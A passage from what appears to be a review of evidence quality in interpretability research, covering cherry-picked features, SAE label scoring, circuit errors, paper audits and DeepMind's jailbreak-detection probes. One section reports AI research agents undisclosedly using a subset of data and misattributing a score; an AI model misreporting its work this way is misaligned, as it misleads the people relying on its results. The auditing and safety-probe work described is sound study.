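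The study proposes a test that would catch the problem. For each feature, it finds others that tend to be active on the same text. It then pairs a passage that activates only the first feature with one that activates only one of the others, and asks the scorer which passage fits the first feature's description better. A description that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. The test would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the scorer as a single detection test, and the study hasn't yet run it. The study's evidence comes from labels that people wrote. It argues that descriptions by language models would overlap at least as much, which is plausible since they tend to be short and generic, but it didn't measure this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the survey of 138 studies, adopts the same standard, treating a label backed only by chosen examples as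 weak evidence and reserving its highest grade for descriptions that survive counterexamples and tell a feature apart from similar ones.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with expert judgement across a whole dictionary, the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The features had descriptions from three language models, and each description had three scores. Three experts, working separately for about two hours each, sorted the features by type of failure. Each expert gave final labels to about 100 features by hand, and a simple classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest.

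| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy, with no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Description missed a pattern in the wording | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Description missed the topic or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Features given a final label by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |

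All three experts blamed most failures on the features themselves rather than on the descriptions. If they are right, better explainers would help only a little with this dictionary, and researchers would do more good by improving how they train autoencoders.

The study also tested a rule that sorted features by their automated scores alone. One of the researchers had labelled 233 features more carefully, with help from a language model, and the rule classed 58 per cent of the noisy ones as well explained. Automated scores also missed failures that an expert could see only by reading descriptions side by side. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description was accurate when read alone.

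The percentages in the table are much less certain than a count of 16,384 features suggests. Kim and colleagues scored the labels on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the careful labels in every category. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because the software was designed to show the experts many ambiguous features and the test set consisted of those. Still, the classifier supplied over 99 per cent of the labels behind each percentage.

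A random sample would have been better for estimating the success rate. An expert could have labelled 100 randomly drawn features without using a classifier. If half of them were well explained, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points either way. The features the experts did label can't serve as that sample, because the software had picked them for being typical or hard to classify. One expert suggested adding a random sample to check the classifier.

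### How the denominator shrinks

Scoring every feature avoids selection only if the final rate counts every feature. Some features drop out at the first step because they are never active on the text used, and how many drop out depends on the text. In the Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of features were never active in their 10 million tokens of web text, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times. When they switched to text closer to what the autoencoder was trained on, only 1 per cent were never active. If 75 per cent of the active features had good descriptions in both cases, the rate across all features would be 64 per cent on the web text and 74 per cent on the text closer to the training data.

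Filters can remove far more than that. *ScopeSAE*, which proposes a new way of training autoencoders, reports that the language model GPT-4o rated 100 features from a filtered pool at an average of 4.44 out of 5 for interpretability. The main text calls these features a random sample, and only an appendix mentions the filtering. To pass the filter, a feature had to reach an activation above 15 and be active in at least four contexts. Only 5,319 of the 16,384 features (32 per cent) passed. Almost none of the rejected features were dead, since 99.8 per cent of the dictionary was active at least once.

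The score of 4.44 is thus an estimate for about a third of the dictionary. The average for the whole dictionary would be about 2.1 if all the other features scored 1, the lowest mark, and about 4.8 if they all scored 5. The true average is probably somewhere in between, because a feature with weak activity can still have a clear meaning, but the sample provides no evidence about where.

The comparison between methods may well be sound despite the filter. For a standard TopK autoencoder, only 2,916 features passed the same filter, and they averaged 4.15. If strongly active features are easier to interpret, the filter helped the standard method more, and ScopeSAE still scored higher. However, neither average describes a typical feature.

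The dictionary is only one of many that training could have produced. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no close match in any of the other eight. Features that turned up in more of the runs had higher detection scores on average, so recurrence seems to be a sign of quality. But the full distribution of scores shows that a substantial number of unmatched features also had good descriptions. One example, which Paulo and Belrose chose for its high score of 0.865, was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even a dictionary in which every feature had a perfect description would therefore leave out concepts that another run would have found.

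### Describable features and explained computation

A high share of describable features is easy to mistake for a high share of the model explained. The features only approximate the original activity h, and the full equation is

h = b + Dz + e,

where Dz is the contribution of the features, b is a constant and e is the reconstruction error, the part that the autoencoder failed to capture. The success rate counts features in z, so whatever is in e never enters the count, however much it matters to the model.

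ScopeSAE's features were more readable than the TopK autoencoder's, but it left out more of the model's activity. Its reconstruction error, measured by squared size, was 24 per cent of the original activity, compared with 13 per cent for the TopK autoencoder. When its developers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activity, the model got better at predicting the next token, so they argue that what the autoencoder drops is mostly unhelpful to prediction. That may be a good reason to use the method for steering a model. It is a weaker defence of the method as an explanation, because the original model does have that activity and makes worse predictions with it. Someone who wants to know why the model made a mistake may need the part that the autoencoder dropped.

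Features also differ in how much they contribute to the reconstruction. Suppose 90 per cent of a dictionary's features have good descriptions, but the other 10 per cent are active so often that they make up half of the reconstructed activity. If the reconstruction captures 76 per cent of the original activity, the well-described features cover roughly 0.5 × 0.76 = 38 per cent of it. The calculation is rough because features overlap, but a gap this large could easily arise in practice, since very active features tend to be the hardest to interpret.

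Even if descriptions covered the activity, they would not explain the computation, because the model's behaviour also depends on what later layers do with each active feature. To study that effect, researchers change the feature and observe the output. If they replace the original activity with an edited reconstruction, they also remove the reconstruction error e, which may itself change the output. The survey of 138 studies recommends adding only the edit to the original activity. If z′ is the edited list of features, the new activity is h + D(z′ − z), which keeps the error. This test can show that changing the feature changes the output, but not how much of the model's normal computation goes through described features.

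## Tests of whether highlighted examples are representative

The informal comparison between the cover images of *Feature Visualization* and more typical ones used two different networks, so it could not isolate the effect of hand-picking. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, giving people the same task for hand-picked and random units from a single network, InceptionV1.

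### Hand-picked and random units in one network

A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and must pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. In one version of the task the example images are photographs, and in the other they are synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

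Ten people each judged 45 units. Of these, 36 were chosen at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of nine layers. The other nine were hand-picked, one per layer. Most of the hand-picked units came from a list of especially interpretable units in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and Borowski and colleagues chose the units for two layers themselves.

Across all units, people were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples and 82 per cent with synthetic images. They did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern.

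That conclusion is a bit stronger than the data support. An analysis in the paper's appendix that combines both kinds of example image finds a small but statistically significant advantage for hand-picked units (p = 0.035). The experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage. For each kind of image, it collected 90 answers about hand-picked units and 360 about random units. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points with synthetic images and six with photographs. With photographs, people did so well on random units that there was little room to do better on hand-picked ones.

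The hand-picked units also all came from the pooling branch, compared with a quarter of the random ones, so a difference between branches could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of hand-picking. The statistical tests treated the people as the sample, not the units, so they indicate whether other people would find these nine units easier but provide little evidence about hand-picked units in general.

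The main limitation is probably that the task was easy. Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from opposite extremes to find people's best possible performance. People could often choose correctly by matching a colour or a texture. The researchers say they were often surprised by correct choices and couldn't tell how participants had made them.

### Stronger selection and other networks

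Several of the same researchers later ran the task on a much larger scale. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine vision models, with about 30 people judging each unit. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy differed little between models but considerably between units within the same model, so the choice of which units to show could still affect how interpretable a model appears.

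Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, tested this more directly. They replaced the participant with a program that compares images. For a new photograph q, let d(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program's estimated probability of a correct answer is

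p = σ(α[d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q⁻ is the other one, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. Averaging p over 20 pairs of photographs gives the unit's score. Across units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82.

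The researchers then took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in InceptionV1 and another network, ResNet-50, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. Their accuracy was close to the program's predictions, which were about 99 per cent for the best units and about 60 per cent for the worst.

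Selection can therefore make a large difference, even in the network where Borowski and colleagues found only a small one. The most likely explanation is that the selection was much stronger than theirs. InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 units, so the best 42 are about 0.6 per cent of them, and a program that scores every unit is more thorough than a person browsing. A researcher who sorts a dictionary of millions of features by some score and displays the top ten selects even more strongly.

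Results also depend on the choice of network. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, and InceptionV1 had the highest average, so even the random units in the 2020 experiment came from an unusually interpretable network. The model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, but much of the variation came from the worst units. Some models had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance, which a display of good examples would not reveal.

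More recent networks may be less interpretable. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and to describe what it represents. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The four foundation models they tested, which are trained for general use, were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained to classify labelled images. A success rate from InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence about vision foundation models.

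Showing only the best examples would be even more misleading in a case from a language model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) splits the weights of attention heads in Pythia 125M into separate directions, translates each direction into a list of words, and scores how well the words belong together. Most directions scored no better than directions from random weights, while a minority scored far higher. The ten best lists would look impressive but be nothing like the typical one. A program scored the lists rather than people, but the comparison with random weights makes the result more convincing, since even random weights scored highly under some of the scoring methods.

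### The strongest examples of a single unit

A representative sample of units can still mislead if researchers look only at the inputs that activate each unit most. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in the 2023 study by making the task slightly harder for two of the nine models. They kept the same example images but took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more than about 99% of others do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic example images it fell almost to chance.

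The drop in accuracy for a unit was only weakly related to how easy the unit had been at first. Choosing units because their strongest examples look clear is therefore not a reliable way to find units that people understand more broadly.

An earlier paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph mattered to units randomly sampled from InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch hidden in a different place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. They were right 68 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic images of what activates the unit, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of example, and 60 per cent with no examples. The examples therefore added at most eight points, and most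 of the participants' success came from general guesses about what matters in a photograph.

A unit can appear to represent completely different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 shared a theme within each dataset, so a dashboard made from any one dataset would look convincing. In questions from Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag.

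Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were the strongest examples or chosen at random. They counted a pattern only if both annotators found one.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a random neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for an arbitrary direction | 33 | 82% |
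| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A study that used one dataset could have reported these results as a success rate of 80 per cent. But across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, so many of the interpretations would not have held on another dataset. Arbitrary directions also did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern in a direction was not evidence that the model used it.

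Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction form a different cluster in each dataset. Annotators contributed too, since some were much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

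They did find some meaning that carried over between datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across five equal groups of sentences, ordered by the neuron's activation. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It appeared in 23 to 30 per cent of pairs within a single dataset and in 1.9 per cent in all four datasets, so roughly one in 14 of the single-dataset trends was general. This share is low, but chance would produce far fewer trends common to all four datasets.

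Some kinds of neuron may be less vulnerable to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, and argues that they should behave consistently because their role is tied to that word. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. Two parts are weak evidence of consistency, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its peak only in certain contexts. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units than BERT's neurons, but a dashboard drawn from a single text collection can't show that the units are cleaner.

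### Repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on another model

In 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which showed striking features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper also demonstrated steering, in which researchers turn a feature up or down while the model writes. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce this work on Llama 3.1 because outsiders had no access to Claude's internal activity. They looked for features with clear labels, checked which texts activated them, and used them to steer the model. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and larger numbers turn the feature up further.

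| Feature label (shortened) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee | Text in English, German and Japanese | Active on coffee words in all three |
| Mentions of coffee | Steering "My favorite drink is" | A margarita became coffee |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | Steering cheerful openings | The text turned sad |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Text about photography | Active on a camera's "exposure" |
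| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Short phrases | Active on "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Mentions of tennis | Steering "My favorite sport is" | Baseball became soccer at 1 and tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Steering "My favorite drink is" | Coffee at 5, but hot tea at 6 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Steering "An example for a bird is" | A hummingbird became an American robin |

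The basic demonstrations replicated for both concrete concepts, such as coffee, and more abstract ones. For example, a feature for hypothetical statements made the model write "would have" far more often.

The labels were much less reliable. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects. In one layer, the researchers took five coffee-related features and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The features did not respond most to the words chosen for them, so the labels did not help in choosing which feature to use.

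The effects of steering also depended on where and how strongly the researchers applied it. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early ones, and had little effect in late ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used a middle layer, which is a sensible choice for finding interesting features, but its demonstrations shouldn't be taken as typical of the whole network. Ronge and colleagues also question a later Anthropic test of 29 features, which found that moderate steering did little harm to a model's scores on a general knowledge test, because a feature with no effect would also have passed.

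The failures are limited evidence. The public autoencoders were far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which had about 34 million features, and a different language model had written the labels, so better tools might have avoided some of the problems. Each steered text was also a single, randomly sampled continuation of 70 tokens. The soccer result might have been a fluke, and running the same prompt 50 times would have shown how often tennis came up.

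The failures are also selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Anthropic's features. But they are good evidence that a successful demonstration doesn't guarantee success with another feature or steering coefficient.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

Researchers who study circuits often choose tasks the model does well, so most of their evidence comes from correct answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the resulting circuits also explain the model's errors. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, a standard test for GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Katie and Sara went to the park, and Sara gave a bone to", the model should choose "Katie". It chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

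Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and circuits found by three automated methods. They replaced the activity outside each circuit with its average over other examples and checked whether the circuit still chose the same name as the full model.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
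| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automated) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automated) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits matched fewer, because they usually gave the correct name where the model gave the wrong one.

This would barely show in an overall score. The hand-made circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts, and it would still agree on 98.6 per cent if it had missed every error.

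Circuits may match a model's errors less often than its correct answers partly because the model often makes errors by a small margin, so any small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. For one circuit in Llama 3.1, on multiple-choice science questions, the difference in margin explained the gap. The circuit matched 80 per cent of all correct answers and 54.9 per cent of errors, but only 46.7 per cent of the correct answers chosen by a similar margin to the errors. But on the task with the two names, the gap remained for every circuit.

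Circuits can match most of a model's errors. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, one automated circuit matched 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that the hand-made circuit for the two names had left out and added 63 of them, each at a specific position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached 41.3 per cent at most.

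Some of the missing heads carried information about the object being given, which doesn't affect the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with information about a "snack" in the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced, that circuit gave the correct name in 107 of them. The original circuit left out the object's influence, so it could explain how GPT-2 finds the right name but not why an irrelevant word sometimes leads it to the wrong one.

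In one of their numerical tests of attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the model had predicted the next token correctly, so the test provides no evidence about incorrect predictions. Results could differ on those, and someone investigating a model's failures would need to run the test on them too.

### Averages that hide reversed effects

An average over a whole dataset can mislead, just as selected examples can. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two cases that its author came across. In one, a model's answers to questions about gun rights were steered, and the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as the steering became stronger. But for a significant fraction of the individual questions, steering moved the answer the wrong way.

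A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 30 percentage points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on another 30. The average effect is

(70 × 30 − 30 × 20) / 100 = 15 points.

A method that raised the probability by 15 points on every prompt would have the same average, but the first method makes things worse on nearly a third of prompts. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to use steering as a safeguard.

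The other case was an autoencoder feature in the task Zhang and colleagues studied, choosing between two names. The feature was involved only when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It had seemed important for the task as a whole, and the average effect of removing it supported that view, but the average combined a real effect on some prompts with no effect on the rest.

The note's author suggests reporting the variance along with the mean. That would help, but the variance can also be high when every effect is in the expected direction and only the sizes differ. The share of inputs on which the effect is reversed would be more informative, as long as the researchers repeat each measurement often enough to distinguish a reversal from noise.

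### Where the studies agree and clash

These studies agree more about whether highlighted inputs are representative than about whether highlighted units are. People understood vision units less well outside the images that activated those units most strongly, most of BERT's patterns did not carry over to other datasets, and most circuits explained correct answers better than errors. The Python circuit is an exception, and in some other cases the gap disappears when correct answers and errors are matched for how close the model's decision was. Still, for images, sentences and prompts, explanations generally held up less well beyond the highlighted examples.

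The evidence about units is mixed, as we should expect, because the effect of hand-picking depends on how well typical units do on the test. Perfect selection can raise the pass rate by only ten points if 90 per cent of units already pass, as on the easy task with InceptionV1, but by 80 points if only 20 per cent pass, which is closer to the situation with Pythia's attention weights. The small difference that Borowski and colleagues found therefore shouldn't be generalized to harder tests or other kinds of unit.

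None of these studies mixed the features displayed in a prominent language-model paper with random features from the same dictionary and gave them to people who didn't know which were which. That would be the most direct test of whether the published examples are typical. It would need about 100 features of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 90 and 75 per cent. A single paper rarely highlights that many, so researchers would probably have to combine examples from several papers and match each example with random features from its own dictionary.

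## Audits of published papers and researchers' revised estimates of progress

An audit that checks many interpretability papers against the same questions is needed to find out how often they leave out what a reader needs to judge them, because tests of particular examples can't show this. Three studies from 2026 come closest to such an audit, though none counts how many papers give a denominator for their examples.

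### Rerunning the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that check a research project by reading its write-up, inspecting its code and data, and rerunning its experiments. Only ten of the 30 projects they tested it on were published work by people. An AI agent had produced the other 20, which were ten attempts to replicate known results and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

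MechEvalAgent uses a yes-or-no checklist that covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether someone else could repeat the experiments, and whether the findings hold on a new model or new data. Three of the researchers filled in the same checklist by hand, one person per project, which took 2.2 hours on average. They identified 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. When the researchers removed its access to the code, or its ability to run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. It also marked too many items as failures, so judging such projects by reading alone seems unreliable.

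More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, but this figure exaggerates the problem. About ten of these items apply to a typical project. A project with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each one would still have an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one. The researchers also ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed an item 10 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so 27 per cent of the time. The share of all items passed is a better guide to the projects' quality, and it was 78.9 per cent for the human-written ones.

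Some of the 51 extra issues are matters of interpretation. MechEvalAgent often marked code as redundant when the human reviewers didn't, and the two agreed on this item for only 30 to 40 per cent of projects. This item could account for about 20 of the 51 issues.

Two of the failures involved hidden selection. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the AI agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72, while the human reviewer missed the problem. The selection had lowered the correlation, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that. In a project on multilingual instructions, the AI agent reported one neuron's score as an average over several tasks when it came only from translation. A human reviewer caught this error, but MechEvalAgent didn't.

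AI agents produced both projects, so they show that an audit can uncover hidden selection, but not how often published papers contain it. The checklist has no item on how many cases the researchers tried or how they chose the ones they show. The closest item is whether the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Four of the ten human-written projects and all 20 of the others failed it.

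### Looking for stated assumptions

*Position* audits causal claims, such as the claim that a certain circuit produces a behaviour. Researchers often support these claims by copying activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checking whether the answer changes. A change supports the claim only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. One is that the copying doesn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

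*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the survey of 138 studies, has a small example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a model's activity consists of three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A gives the activity h_A = (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Prompt B gives h_B = (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The third number is responsible for the difference. A researcher who believes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is responsible copies that part of A's activity into B:

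h_B + v(v · (h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0).

The output for B is now 1, the same as for A. The researcher's explanation is still wrong, even though this result seems to confirm it. The intervention left the third number unchanged. It transferred a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which was 0 on both prompts before the intervention.

For *Position*, one coder examined ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as enough support for a causal claim. Three others did so with caveats, and the remaining two distinguished the measure from the claim.

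Two coders then applied the same questions to 30 papers, using only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the venue. They judged that 19 or 26 papers relied on a measure of success in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. They found no section on assumptions for any of the 30, but an abstract can't show whether the main text has one, so this result adds little to finding none in the original ten papers.

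The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper's authors had disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa = 0.26). *Position* treats this as further evidence that papers are unclear, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

### Sorting 138 studies by what they claim

The survey covers work on sparse autoencoders up to 12 October 2026. Its register records how each study obtained its features, what the researchers did with them and why. A separate scale defines weak, moderate and stronger evidence for each kind of claim. For example, a few selected successes are weak evidence that a method can control a model's behaviour. Stronger evidence includes tests for side effects and comparisons with other methods, with the same opportunities for selection and tuning for each.

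The scale applies to individual claims instead of whole papers, and the published tallies count topics and methods. According to the survey, these tallies don't show how common any practice is across the field.

The survey describes cases where selection affects a result. Some studies use features to analyse why adding words to a search query helps, but they look only at additions that did help. The survey recommends testing on unselected queries. Another study examined circuits for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Its intervention raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. If the paper had shown only the first template, readers would not have known how much the gain depended on the template.

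No published study seems to have counted how many interpretability papers state the number of cases they tried or the rule they used to choose the ones they highlight. The three audits can't be used to estimate this, because a paper could have working code and state all its assumptions while displaying the best ten features out of 10,000. With fairly little work, two people could estimate the share to within about ten percentage points by reading the full text of 100 randomly chosen papers.

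### Whether readers allow for selection

Without such a count, nobody can say how much of the literature leaves readers unable to tell how typical its examples are. Even if most of it does, readers may not have been misled. Selective presentation has inflated researchers' sense of what they understand only if the examples are better than typical cases, readers fail to allow for that, and their beliefs or spending change as a result. Direct tests of representativeness give good evidence that highlighted inputs are often untypical and mixed evidence about highlighted units. Much less is known about how readers interpret them.

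In principle, allowing for selection makes a large difference. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, then sees ten good examples. The reader's average estimate of the success rate rises from 50 to 92 per cent if they treat the examples as a random sample, but stays at about 50 per cent if they assume that the researchers picked them from a very large number of attempts.

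A reader who thinks that both are equally likely should end up close to the lower figure. Averaged over all possible success rates, a random sample of ten would be entirely good only one time in 11, while a selected set nearly always would be. The probability that the sample was random is therefore

P(random | ten good) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1) = 1/12,

and the estimated success rate is about 53 per cent (1/12 × 92 + 11/12 × 50). Unless the reader has good reason to expect a random sample, ten good examples out of ten are mostly a sign that somebody chose them.

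Experts don't always allow enough for how examples are selected. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many addition features when they relied on text examples, even though they were reading their own dashboards. But their mistake was about which inputs represent a feature, so it doesn't show that readers of a paper with ten clear features conclude that most features are clear.

Some experts were cautious from early on. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, one participant considered the early SAE results good news overall but remained sceptical because current work failed to explain much of the models' performance. Leading papers also encouraged caution. Anthropic asked readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed that their method gave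 satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, but they published this estimate in 2025, after much of the enthusiasm for SAEs had built up.

Readers can't tell from the examples alone how much to discount them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* found that cherry-picking doesn't necessarily lower the usual quality scores for explanations and can even raise them.

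An experiment could have researchers read the same paper with or without the number of attempts, estimate how well the method would do on a random sample, and say how sure they were. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment, in which AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript, which shows that the tools didn't add useful understanding on that task. Showing that the tools created a false sense of understanding would require evidence that they made the agents more confident without making them more accurate.

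### Casper's ten predictions

In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one critic, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, made ten predictions about what the company's next SAE paper would contain. Only the first three came true, according to the Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, which lists all ten with his probabilities.

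| What Casper thought the paper might include | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Removing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE better than by standard methods | 20% | No |
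| Using an SAE to limit a model's abilities on unfamiliar inputs | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs or failures | 15% | No |
| Making a model more robust by training it with disturbed features | 10% | No |
| Fixing a fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making edits that nobody had chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper's probabilities add up to an expected 3.74 items, and the paper delivered three. He concluded that it fell short of his expectations and complained that Anthropic kept presenting cherry-picked demonstrations without showing that SAEs could compete with other methods on practical tasks.

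The shortfall is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. The last seven probabilities add up to 1, and if the seven outcomes were independent, there was a 33 per cent chance that none of them would happen. The paper was close to what Casper had forecast. The table does support his complaint about the kind of evidence in the paper. He gave a 95 per cent chance that it would feature edits to hand-picked features, and only a 5 per cent chance that it would feature edits that weren't picked to suit the method.

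Casper's predictions also show that at least one reader had allowed in advance for the selection of examples. But he was already a critic, so his predictions don't represent the field as a whole.

Some people who replied to Casper thought the criticism was too strong. Nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, and outsiders couldn't run that experiment, but they could do many of the practical comparisons themselves. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as an existence claim, but it doesn't show how often the method would help with a task that somebody else had chosen.

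Manifold's market asked whether researchers would have publicly achieved at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" after its creator invited objections. The threshold was high, so the result doesn't show how many of the seven missing items other researchers had achieved by then.

Casper also worried about the effect on people outside the field. He pointed to a policy paper in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told policymakers that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being "black boxes". Others replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done, so the fault lay with the firm. Casper found this largely fair but still wanted to know where such misconceptions came from. The example doesn't establish that selected examples led to the inflated claim,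 since the firm invests in AI companies and may have had other motives for making it.

### Why Google DeepMind lowered its expectations

The best-documented change of mind in the field came in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in an informal report. To find out whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't, the team had tried to detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safeguards).

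The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one layer. The team compared it with probes that used only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets that included new jailbreaks.

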